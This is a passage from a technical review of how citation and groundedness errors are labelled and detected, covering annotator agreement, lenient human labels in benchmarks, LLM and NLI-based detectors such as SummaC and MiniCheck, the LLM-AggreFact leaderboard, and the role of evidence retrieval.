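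Annotators can also disagree because they find different evidence. Sarol's annotators had to search whole articles, and several sentences in an article can bear on the same claim. If one annotator finds the sentence that supports a claim and another finds only a vaguer one, they can reach different verdicts even if they agree on what both sentences mean. Other datasets that link citing sentences to sentences in the source have had the same problem, with agreement between 0.16 and 0.52. In VeriCite, the dataset from *How Are Citations Wrong?*, each citation comes with its evidence passage.

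Searching can't be the whole explanation, because medical auditors also have to find the evidence in a long source. People selected the evidence for He's corpus as well, choosing an average of 7.27 sentences per claim, compared with 1.24 per citation in Sarol's corpus. A larger selection may be less likely to omit the decisive sentence, though neither study tested this.

Constructed errors might be easier to agree on, since someone made each one to fit a definition. The VeriCite figures are a weak test of that idea. The samples had only 15 and 49 citations, and in the smaller one a single changed verdict moves kappa by about 0.08. Both samples also consisted entirely of distorted citations, so the two annotators were agreeing on the *type* of error, and the kappas don't show whether they would agree that a citation was wrong at all. The experts in He's study agreed at least as well on natural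 errors.

Training is the remaining possible explanation, and the evidence for it is suggestive. Agreement among Sarol et al.'s annotators rose after they had reconciled their first verdicts, although the articles also changed between the phases. He et al. ran several pilot rounds and revised their guidelines after each one to clarify borderline cases. Part of the gap between 0.31 and 0.75 may exist because Sarol et al. measured agreement while the students were still learning the task.

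Among these studies, only He's merging of labels varied one factor and held the others fixed. I tentatively think that training, the search for evidence and the wording of the labels all affect agreement, and that the number of labels has little effect.

### People pass summaries that are mostly right

Most groundedness benchmarks test summaries and answers instead of citations, and their human labels have a further problem. Under the usual rule, a summary is grounded only if every sentence in it is, but the benchmarks generally record one verdict for the whole summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether the people who gave these verdicts applied this rule.

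Five LLM judges labeled each sentence of each summary in four benchmarks 1 for grounded or 0 for ungrounded. Each summary then received two scores from each judge, the minimum and the mean of its sentence labels. The minimum applies the strict rule, since a single 0 makes the whole summary 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one error scores 0.67. If people follow the strict rule and the judges are accurate, human verdicts should correlate more closely with the minimum than with the mean.

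On two of the benchmarks, the mean correlated better with the labels than the minimum did for all five judges. On HaluEval, the larger of these two and the largest benchmark overall with 20,000 examples, the correlation for the biggest judge, Qwen3-32B, was 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. On the other two benchmarks, the mean did better for only three of the five judges. But in a simulation of one of those, AggreFact-CNN, the gap between the two correlations was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from people who averaged, so a small gap doesn't rule out that many of a benchmark's labelers averaged.

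Judge errors could also explain these results. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence out of ten, the minimum drops to 0 but the mean only to 0.9, so such errors could make the mean look better even if people followed the strict rule perfectly. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, to produce these results, the judges would have to mislabel at least 17.5% of sentences on one benchmark and at least 32.2% on another, and that no error rate below 50% would be enough on the others. They then labelled the sentences of 100 summaries by hand and found that every judge's error rate was below the threshold.

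The calculation assumes that every sentence is equally likely to be grounded, independently of its neighbours, which is unlikely in real summaries. Some of the hand-labelled samples are also small. On AggreFact-Other, the second benchmark where all five judges favoured the mean, the annotator marked 54% of the sentences as unclear or as fragments, leaving only 28 to measure the judges against.

More convincing is a review that doesn't need this assumption. Zhang and colleagues picked out "suspicious" summaries, which people had passed although all five judges flagged at least one sentence, and reread the flagged sentences against the source:

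| Benchmark | Suspicious share of summaries that people passed | Flagged sentences confirmed as ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The 27 HaluEval sentences came from 25 summaries, so at least 22 of those summaries contained a real error. If they are typical, about 12% of the HaluEval summaries labelled as grounded are not. Some of the errors are leftover website boilerplate, which a reader might reasonably ignore. Others are invented details, swapped names and overstatements, much like the distortions found in citation audits.

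Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency within sentences when they repeated the comparison on two datasets where people had judged single sentences. This time they split each sentence into smaller claims, and the mean again did better for every judge. In the two-part claim about drug X, for example, the first half is right, and a hurried reader could miss the error about hospital admissions.

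### Agreeing that a claim is unsupported

*NewsScope* (Pandya, 2026) gives a small but clear example of raters agreeing on good claims but not on bad ones. NewsScope is a program that extracts factual claims from news articles. One annotator judged whether the articles supported 400 of these claims, and a second rejudged 160 of them, half chosen at random and half chosen for their difficulty.

Positive agreement is the share of "supported" verdicts that the other rater matched, and negative agreement is the same share for adverse verdicts. On the random half, positive agreement was 94.6%, negative agreement was 25.0%, and kappa was 0.36. If Pandya used the standard formulas, these percentages imply that the raters agreed that 53 claims were supported and one was not, and split on six. The remaining 20 claims presumably received at least one "unclear" verdict. On the difficult half, positive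 agreement fell to 79.6%, negative agreement rose to 38.7%, and kappa was 0.26.

Pandya cites the 94.6% as confirmation that the labels are reliable, which is true for supported claims. But the main result compares two programs whose claims were 89.4% and 93.7% supported. That difference depends on a small number of adverse verdicts, and the raters rarely agreed on verdicts of that kind.

### People and language models judging the same passages

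*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, between trained human judges and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. The answers came from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search technology. In one part of it, participants built systems that retrieve passages from the web and write an answer citing them. The judges and GPT-4o each read an answer sentence and the first passage it cited, then rated the support as full, partial or none.

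On 22 topics the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdict. These are the shares of the 6,742 pairs that received each label:

| Verdict | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

The human judge and GPT-4o gave the same verdict for 56% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.33. Their most serious disagreement was over citations where the human judge found no support. GPT-4o agreed on only 39% of these and usually chose partial support instead.

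For another 14 topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own. Agreement rose to 72%, or a kappa of about 0.57. The different topics could explain some of the increase, but at least part of it probably comes from judges accepting the label they were shown. A benchmark built this way would give GPT-4o a higher score than one whose judges hadn't seen its labels, even if those labels were the same.

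Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disputed pairs. This person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs from the first set of topics and with the original human judge on 31%. For the second set, the figures were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to human judges.

The result shows that a human label isn't automatically right when a model disagrees with it. But it comes from one extra reader, and the sample contains only disputes, so it excludes cases where the judge and GPT-4o chose the same wrong label. The extra reader also favoured one label, choosing full support for half of these pairs, whereas GPT-4o chose partial support for about half and the original judges chose no support for 47%. A second model, Llama 3.1, mostly agreed with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.60 on the first set of disputes. That may mean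 that GPT-4o was right, or only that the two models tend to choose the same label.

Some of the human mistakes were oversights. One answer sentence said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the cited passage gives both ages as 19, but the human judge marked the sentence as having no support. Judges missed statements in the middle or at the end of passages, even though the passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long. They also marked some sentences as fully supported when the passage didn't support them at all, possibly because they already knew the fact. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of the answer sentence, or marked a sentence as partially supported because the passage was on a similar theme.

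Even so, the human judges and GPT-4o ranked the systems in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.79. Averaging over many answers smooths out much of the disagreement about single sentences. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare two systems but still be unreliable at telling whether a particular citation is wrong.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which uses a language model to check whether the sources in medical answers support each statement. An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that the automated verdicts agreed with the consensus of three US-licensed physicians 88% of the time. In an article for Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, the researchers add that the doctors agreed with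 each other less often than that.

The comparison favors the model. Its answers were checked against the doctors' consensus, which is less error-prone than the individual doctors who were checked against each other. Suppose each doctor is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two doctors will then agree on about 75% of statements. A majority vote of three will be right 94% of the time, and a fourth doctor, no better than the rest, will agree with that vote on 81%. So the model could agree with the consensus more often than doctors agree with each other without being more accurate than they are. A fair test would compare the model with a doctor who had no part in the consensus.

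### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

The effect of wrong labels on a score is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, a detector is right with probability *a*, and a share *e* of the human labels is wrong. The detector gets credit when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong, since they then give the same verdict. If the two kinds of mistake are independent,

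observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A detector that is right 95% of the time, on a benchmark where 10% of labels are wrong, scores 86% (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). A perfect detector would score 90%. Differences between detectors are multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so two detectors whose true accuracies are ten points apart end up eight points apart.

The same reasoning shows that a detector can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because it makes fewer mistakes. Two people who are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, agree on 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82% of citations. The detector with 95% accuracy agrees with either of them on 86%.

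In practice, a detector's mistakes are often not independent of the human checkers' mistakes. A detector that copies every human mistake on the same benchmark scores 100% although it is right only 90% of the time, and it ranks above one that is right 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own results. If people average over sentences, a detector that does the same can rank above a stricter and better one.

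One-sided labelling mistakes distort precision in particular. In the earlier hypothetical example of scoring a detector, 20 of the 100 citations were wrong. If the human labellers had passed five of those 20 because each claim was mostly right, a perfect detector would still flag all 20. The five errors that the labellers missed would count as false alarms, so the detector's measured precision would be 15 out of 20, or 75%.

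High agreement with human checkers is still useful because it shows that a detector can stand in for those checkers on similar material. That may be all a journal editor needs if the alternative is no check at all. But high agreement can't show that the detector finds errors the checkers overlook, and if most of the citations are sound, it shows little about how well the detector finds errors of any kind.

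Learning more requires someone to reread the source, even where the verdicts agree. In the smaller VeriCite sample, an expert reviewed the labels on which both annotators had agreed and confirmed 83.3% of them. Since the sample had 15 citations, that must mean the expert confirmed ten out of 12 and rejected two. Planting errors, as Verma did, provides answers that depend less on anyone's judgement, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones authors make themselves.

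## How an NLI-based detector reaches a verdict, and what its labels can express

Since a source is usually far longer than the texts that NLI models learn from, most detectors wrap the model in a procedure of five steps:

1. Split the text into claims, usually one per sentence.
2. Cut the source into chunks, which can be single sentences or blocks of several hundred words.
3. Pair every claim with every chunk, and have the NLI model estimate the probability that the chunk entails the claim.
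4. Combine these probabilities into one score for the text.
5. Flag the text if its score falls below a threshold.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, work through a small case with four source sentences and a three-sentence summary. The last summary sentence has no support in the source. Their NLI model gave these probabilities of entailment:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
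|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The detector keeps the highest number in each column, since a source only has to support a claim once. The third sentence gets 0.04, so it stands out clearly. But when Laban and colleagues ran an NLI model on the whole source and the whole summary at once, it gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, which hid the error.

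Keeping only the highest score can reject sound citations and pass unsupported claims. Suppose the article on drug X describes its patients in the methods section and reports their night wakings in the results. No single chunk then entails the faithful claim about adults with mild asthma, so a sound citation gets a low score. Each extra chunk also adds a chance that the model will wrongly give a high score. If it did so for 1% of chunks, independently, an unsupported claim would pass about 10% of the time against a source split into 10 chunks and 87% of the time against one split into 200 sentences.

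Real slips are not independent, but Laban and colleagues also worried about outliers, so they built a second version of SummaC that uses more than the maximum. It sorts all the probabilities for a summary sentence into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin. On their benchmark, this raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts that the detector passes and the share of unsupported texts that it flags, so a program that passes everything scores 50%.

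### One weak claim among several

The simpler version of SummaC averages the sentence scores. In the example above, the mean of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 is 0.67, so the summary would pass a threshold of 0.5 even though one of its three sentences has no support.

The same thing happens within a single sentence if the detector splits it into sub-claims. Suppose four sub-claims score 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.20. Their mean, 0.775, passes a threshold of 0.5, but their minimum, 0.20, fails. The minimum gives the right verdict under the usual rule that a text is grounded only if all of it is.

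Raising the threshold to 0.8 would catch this case, but not the same error in a longer text. If one claim scores *b* and the other *n* − 1 claims score *s*, the mean is

s − (s − b) / n

so the weak claim counts for less and less as the text grows. The minimum has the opposite problem, because each additional sound claim is another chance of a false alarm. The table shows both effects. It assumes that the weak claim scores 0.20 and the others 0.97, and, for the last column, that 5% of sound claims independently score below the threshold.

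| Claims in the text | Mean with one weak claim | Sound texts that the minimum flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 64% |

Laban and colleagues tried both operators, and the mean reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, against 68.8% for the minimum. Likely reasons include false alarms and lenient human labels of the kind Zhang and colleagues found on other benchmarks.

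A citation checker can mostly avoid the choice, since nobody needs a single score for a whole paper. It can report each sub-claim separately, so an editor can see, for example, that three passed and one did not.

The threshold matters just as much. Laban and colleagues picked a different one for each dataset, using labelled examples from that dataset, which a journal editor will rarely have. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) tested older detectors with one fixed threshold instead, and the score for the second version of SummaC fell from 71.3% to 62.1%.

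### The method from SummaC to MiniCheck

SummaC showed that NLI models could be useful for checking summaries, despite poor results in earlier work. It describes one team that used an NLI model to pick the most faithful of several summaries and ended up with more errors. Another team found that off-the-shelf NLI models judged summaries correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

Laban and colleagues blamed a mismatch in length, since NLI models are trained on pairs of sentences and these teams had run them on whole documents. Their results only partly support this. With a model trained on the corpus of Williams and colleagues, cutting both texts into sentences raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built from revisions to Wikipedia, the score was 72.1% whether or not the texts were cut. Two nearly identical sentences in VitaminC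 often support opposite facts, so a model has to be sensitive to small differences. Better training data apparently improved the detector about as much as cutting up the text did.

*TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) then compared 12 methods on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking claims and paraphrases. Large NLI models were among the best, along with methods that turn a text into questions and check whether the source gives the same answers. Every method did poorly on long inputs. According to *TrueTeacher* (2023), a later paper on training such detectors, the NLI model was T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ANLI. ANLI is a collection of examples that earlier NLI models had got wrong.

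A related TRUE model was trained on about 1.7 million examples from several NLI datasets. It takes a source and a claim and outputs "1" for supported or "0" for unsupported. The score is the probability it assigns to "1". Neutral and contradiction both become "0", so the distinction between them is lost before any threshold is applied.

Zha and colleagues released AlignScore in 2023, broadening the training data rather than enlarging the model. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how they converted datasets from seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrase, into pairs of a context and a claim. AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of about 350 words. Like SummaC, it takes the best chunk's score for each sentence of the claim and averages those scores. The longer chunks give it a chance to connect facts from neighbouring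 sentences.

Tang and colleagues thought that detectors still missed two things: a claim can contain several facts, and the support for one fact can be spread over several sentences. They built training data to teach both. One of their two methods starts from a real claim and works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
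3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one of the sentences left out. One fact now lacks half its support, so this version should no longer support the claim.

The two documents are nearly the same, but only one supports the claim, so a model cannot learn the difference by matching topics or words. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 check the shortened documents and threw out the 53% that still supported the claim. Even so, when three of the researchers judged 40 examples made this way, the automatic label matched their consensus on only 80%.

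Their other method starts from real news articles and removes sentences from those. Together the two methods yielded 14,000 examples, to which Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, relabelling both "neutral" and "contradiction" as unsupported. This is how the best version of MiniCheck compared with older detectors and with GPT-4 in 2024, on ten datasets and with a fixed threshold for the detectors:

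| Detector | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE model | 11 billion | 1,697,000 | 61.0% |
| SummaC, simpler version | 60 million | 371,000 | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4,700,000 | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | No special training | 75.3% |

When Tang and colleagues trained MiniCheck without their synthetic examples, it scored only 59.9%. The largest model in the table after GPT-4 scored lowest, so what a model learns from its training examples seems to matter more here than its size.

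### LLM judges and the division of labour in 2026

Unlike an NLI-based detector, an LLM judge needs only a prompt with the source, the claim and a definition of support. The whole source usually fits in the prompt, so the model can connect information in the methods section with information in the results section. The user can also ask for reasons, a quotation from the source or more than two grades of support. The user can make the judge stricter by rewriting the definition, which is easier than retraining a model but less predictable than changing a threshold.

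Checking claims with a large model takes more time and money than using a small one. Tang and colleagues spent $107 to check about 13,000 claims with GPT-4, and an estimated $0.24 to check them with MiniCheck. Prices have changed since 2024, but programs that need many verdicts quickly still use small models.

One such job is steering a language model while it writes. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-billion-parameter entailment model to judge unfinished sentences. In its example, a language model summarising an article is about to write the name "Jeremy", which the article does not support. The entailment model gives that continuation a low score, the program lowers its probability, and the language model writes the correct name, "Nicky". The entailment model has to judge several candidate words at every step. Other researchers use entailment scores as rewards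 in training.

Another job is guarding a step inside a larger system. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, check claims from conversations, which are full of pronouns. Their program replaces "he" or "it" with a name before looking for evidence, but a wrong name would spoil everything after it. So an NLI model compares the original with the rewritten claim in both directions, and the program computes

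score = 0.4e + 0.2m + 0.4(1 − c)

where *e* is the lower of the two entailment probabilities, *c* is the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, and *m* measures how similar the wording is. If the score is below a threshold, the program keeps the original claim. Unlike most detectors, this one uses contradiction separately. Citation checkers could not copy the two-way test, though, because a faithful citation normally says much less than its source and so does not entail it.

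For verdicts on finished text, some developers now combine both kinds of model. In GauntletScore, two fast models check every claim, and a slower general-purpose model then checks each claim unless both fast models confidently classify it as supported. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report that the fast models settled 20% of claims and were right on 98.7% of those. The slower model still had to check the other 80%, so the fast models reduced its use only modestly.

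### ALCE's citation recall and precision

In 2023, Gao, Yen and colleagues used a TRUE model to grade the citations in AI-written answers, for a benchmark called ALCE. Their two measures have the same names as a detector's recall and precision but describe the answer, not the detector:

- Citation recall is 1 for a statement if all the passages it cites, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise.
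- Citation precision is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the statement by itself and the remaining passages entail it without help.

Suppose an answer claims that drug X was associated with fewer night wakings and fewer hospital admissions. It cites the asthma article, a second article that reports fewer admissions in the same patients, and an article on dust mites. Together, the three articles entail the claim, so recall is 1. If either of the first two is removed, the remaining articles no longer entail the claim, so both of those citations count as precise. Removing the dust mite article changes nothing, so that citation is irrelevant. Average precision is 2 out of 3.

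If the answer cites only the asthma article, recall and precision are both 0, even though the article covers half the claim. The dust mite article, cited alone, would get the same scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their NLI model cannot detect partial support, so it gives lower citation precision than human judges do.

### LLM-AggreFact and its standing in November 2026

Tang and colleagues also assembled LLM-AggreFact, now the main public benchmark for groundedness detectors. It began with ten datasets, and its maintainers have since added an eleventh, for a total of 29,320 test claims. Each item contains a source document, a claim and a human label of supported or unsupported. A detector's final score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets.

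Most of the claims come from AI-written summaries and answers, and none of the datasets is an audit of scientific papers. WiCE is the closest because people wrote both its claims and its citations. It pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the web pages they cite, but it has only 358 test claims, with sources that average about 1,700 words.

Hobbs and Hinson list the systems with the highest averages on 15 November 2026. The table shows these systems with their scores on three of the eleven datasets, and adds two results from 2024 for comparison. AggreFact-CNN contains summaries of news articles, and ExpertQA contains answers to questions from specialists in 32 fields.

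| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 85.8 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 87.1 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.9 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 82.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 75.3, ten datasets | 66.7 | 80.4 | 59.2 |
| MiniCheck (2024) | 74.7, ten datasets | 69.9 | 72.2 | 59.0 |

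The five systems below GauntletScore are "decision models", which companies began to release in 2026. They answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text, so using one is like using an NLI model that accepts any question.

Progress has been slow. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages about 78.4%, only three points above GPT-4 in 2024. It gained nearly seven points on WiCE but only about one each on AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA. All the systems in the table score around 60% on ExpertQA, ten points better than they would by passing every claim. Some of the missing 40 points may be due to labelling mistakes rather than detector errors, given the faults found in benchmark labels elsewhere.

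Hobbs and Hinson say that GauntletScore's lead of 0.06 points over nimble-v4-max means little. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's score runs from 78.5 to 80.5. They founded the company that sells the system, and they keep its code and the identities of its three models secret. But they froze the system before the test, ran it once and published every prediction, so anyone can recompute the score.

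### Reading a summary one sentence at a time

GauntletScore's result on AggreFact-CNN is more interesting than its average. The summaries in that dataset have several sentences and are mostly right, with perhaps one wrong detail. A model that reads such a summary as a single claim tends to pass it. GauntletScore breaks a claim into parts, uses its models to check each part, and confirms the whole claim only if the parts hold, which is close to taking the minimum of the parts' scores.

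GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while the better of its two fast models caught 21 by itself. Hobbs and Hinson traced the verdicts and found 15 summaries that GauntletScore got right and the fast model got wrong. Eight of these depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. If all eight were unsupported, they account for seven of the 9.3 points by which GauntletScore beat that model. But eight is a small number, and the 95% interval for this dataset runs from 69.8% to 83.0%. The slower general-purpose model, which read each summary whole, also did nearly as well on a sample, scoring 75.0% against GauntletScore's 77.1%.

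Tang and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. They split every claim into single facts, counted the claim as supported only if every fact was, and saw no consistent gain. GPT-4 improved by 0.3 points on average and MiniCheck got 1.4 points worse. Splitting also made checking cost two to four times as much, and they advised against it.

Their results for AggreFact-CNN alone differ. Splitting raised GPT-4 from 66.7% to 70.1%, SummaC from 51.1% to 62.4% and AlignScore from 52.4% to 65.6%, but lowered MiniCheck from 69.9% to 65.9%. Claims in most of the other datasets are single sentences of 10 to 30 words, so there is less to split. SummaC and AlignScore already score one sentence at a time, so much of their gain probably came from replacing the average with the strict rule. Choosing a threshold for this dataset gave them most of the same improvement, which is consistent with their averages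 having been too high for a threshold of 0.5.

GauntletScore's strictness hurt its results on WiCE, where it passed only 71% of the supported claims, against 88% for the better fast model, and scored 3.9 points lower. In a sample of its WiCE errors, many were fair paraphrases that it rejected or claims that it failed to confirm because a trivial detail was missing. This is worrying for citation checking because scientists paraphrase in nearly every citation.

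### Audit errors as NLI labels

A detector can only distinguish the cases its labels cover, however well it scores. NLI labels a claim neutral when the source neither entails nor contradicts it, and most citation errors fall into this category.

In the drug X example, a perfect NLI model would label all four claims neutral, although an auditor would want to tell the author something different about each citation. The finding about adults with mild asthma neither establishes nor rules out the widened claim that the drug helps all asthma patients. An association may or may not reflect an effect, so the article leaves the causal claim open. It also doesn't settle the hospital admissions part of the two-part claim, or the unrelated claim about dust mites.

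Sarol and colleagues faced this problem when they trained software on their eight audit labels. They started from MultiVerS, a fact-checking model whose labels are Support, Refute and Not Enough Information. In early experiments the models struggled with finer distinctions, so Sarol and colleagues fitted their labels into these three. The table compares their mapping with the one that the definitions of NLI suggest:

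| Audit label | Citations | By NLI's definitions | Sarol and colleagues' mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCURATE | 1,863 | Entailment | Support |
| INDIRECT | 82 | Entailment | Support |
| CONTRADICT | 92 | Contradiction | Refute |
| MISQUOTE | 38 | Usually contradiction | Refute |
| NOT_SUBSTANTIATE | 243 | Neutral | Refute |
| OVERSIMPLIFY | 111 | Usually neutral | Refute |
| ETIQUETTE | 417 | None, as there is no clear claim to test | Refute |
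| IRRELEVANT | 217 | Neutral | Not Enough Information |

Only 92 of the 901 citations in the Refute class contradict their source. Nearly half are ETIQUETTE, where it is unclear what the author meant to cite. Sarol and colleagues renamed Refute to NOT_ACCURATE, which describes the class better. But MultiVerS had learned from health claims that "refute" means the evidence contradicts the claim, and it now had to learn to include oversimplifications and vague clusters of references too.

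The merged labels do not preserve severity either. Of the 901 citations under Refute, 566 are minor errors, while all 217 under Not Enough Information are major, so a journal editor who treated Refute as the more serious label would usually be wrong.

Sarol and colleagues merged the INDIRECT label with ACCURATE because a second-hand citation often reflects the content of its source correctly. This is reasonable for software that compares a claim with a passage, but it means that even a perfect model would flag at most 1,118 of the 1,200 errors their annotators found.

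A binary detector also merges the remaining classes. It gives the same "unsupported" label to a claim that reverses a finding, one that leaves out the word "mild" and one that cites the wrong article. Tang and colleagues dropped the contradiction label partly because contradictions are rare in their benchmark, and they are also rare in citation audits. Adding the contradiction probability to the entailment probability changed SummaC's balanced accuracy by only −0.4 to +1.0 points, depending on the NLI model. Merging the classes therefore has little effect on a detector's score, but an author can't tell from the label what to fix.

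The numerical score doesn't measure partial support either. A score of 0.5 indicates uncertainty about whether the source entails the claim, not that the source supports half of it. A model that works well should give the two-part claim a score close to zero, since the source clearly doesn't entail the whole claim. Tang and colleagues observe that most detectors give scores near one end of the range or the other, so there are few intermediate scores to interpret as partial support.

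### Attempts to keep the grades

Several datasets originally had finer labels. WiCE annotators could mark a claim as supported, partially supported or not supported. BEGIN, a dataset of chatbot replies, splits the neutral label into hallucinated, off-topic and generic replies, which is close to an auditor's distinction between unsupported and irrelevant claims.

The benchmarks then removed these grades. Honovich and colleagues reduced the labels in all 11 of their datasets to consistent and inconsistent. They argued that most datasets had no finer labels, that a yes or no is enough for filtering out bad text, and that text generators in 2022 made too many errors for finer distinctions to be worthwhile. Five of the original ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact had a grade for partial support, which Tang and colleagues counted as unsupported. Zhang and Abernethy, in their audit of citations, counted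 partial support as full support instead. A detector tuned on LLM-AggreFact would therefore flag partially supported citations that Zhang and Abernethy passed, even if its assessment of every source matched theirs.

SemanticCite (Haan, 2025) retrieves passages from the cited paper and has a fine-tuned language model assign one of four labels. Haan argues for keeping these grades because different errors need different repairs. A writer can fix a partially supported claim by qualifying it, but must find a new source for an unsupported claim or remove it. Citations labeled "uncertain" go to a person for review.

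Haan's own examples show how hard the grades are to separate:

| Label | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Partially supported | Exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in the risk of cardiovascular disease | A reduction of up to 50% in some studies, with varying results |
| Unsupported | Drinking coffee cures cancer | Compounds in coffee may lower the risk of some cancers, but the evidence is inconclusive |
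| Uncertain | Vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis | Effectiveness varies with age, dose and existing deficiency |

All three claims overstate a finding. The claim about coffee goes further than the one about exercise, so a lower grade makes sense. But an auditor would call the vitamin D claim exaggerated, not uncertain.

Haan tested models of three sizes on 112 citations, using GPT-4.1's labels as the reference. The middle one, with four billion parameters, matched those labels 66% of the time and had a macro-F1 of 0.49. These figures measure agreement with another language model, and no person checked whether either model was right.

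Haan also reports a weighted accuracy of 84%, which gives partial credit for near misses. Supported counts as 3, partially supported as 2, unsupported as 1 and uncertain as 0, and the penalty is the distance between the expected and predicted numbers. Weighting errors by size is sensible, but this scale has two flaws. A program that always answered "partially supported" would score at least 67%, as long as uncertain citations were no more common than partially supported ones. Also, calling a sound citation uncertain is penalized more than calling it unsupported, even though the first mistake only means that a person has to check the citation, while the second is a false accusation against the author.

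Splitting claims can also recover some of the grades without new labels. If a detector scores the halves of the two-part claim separately, one pass and one flag amount to partial support, and the author learns which half to fix. Splitting doesn't help with the widened claim, because it is a single assertion about the wrong group of patients. The detector still has to detect that the word "mild" is missing.

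## Finding the passage that should support the claim

To detect that a claim leaves out the word "mild", a checker needs the sentence saying that the patients had mild asthma. A scientific article has hundreds of sentences, so most automated checkers first run a search, called retrieval, to pick out a handful. If the search misses the evidence passage, even a perfect judge will label a sound citation unsupported. If it returns a vaguer sentence on the same subject, a distorted claim may pass.

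Researchers can measure how much retrieval errors reduce a classifier's accuracy by running it twice, first on sentences a program retrieved and then on sentences people marked as evidence.

### The same classifier with retrieved and with marked evidence

Sarol and colleagues ran this comparison on their biomedical corpus, using the citing sentence as the query. BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by the words it shares with a query, first selected the 60 highest-scoring sentences in the cited article. MonoT5, a language model trained to judge relevance, then reordered them. The top five sentences contained 28% of the evidence that the annotators had marked, the top ten contained 40%, and the top 20 contained only 53%. Adding neighbouring sentences to the query raised the top-20 figure to 55%.

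Sarol and colleagues gave the retrieved sentences to MultiVerS, a fact-checking model they had adapted to their merged labels. They also tried GPT-4, with a prompt and four examples.

| Model and evidence | F1, accurate | F1, not accurate | F1, irrelevant | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiVerS, title and abstract | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| MultiVerS, top 5 sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
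| MultiVerS, top 20 sentences | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| MultiVerS, sentences marked by people | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| MultiVerS, marked sentences and marked citing text | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, top 5 sentences | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Replacing 20 retrieved sentences with human-marked ones raised macro-F1 from 0.52 to 0.75, but this gain may overstate how much of the problem is retrieval. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from the irrelevant citations, which have no marked evidence. If the model received a blank for those citations, the blank would have shown that they were irrelevant, a clue it wouldn't get from a real search, which always returns something.

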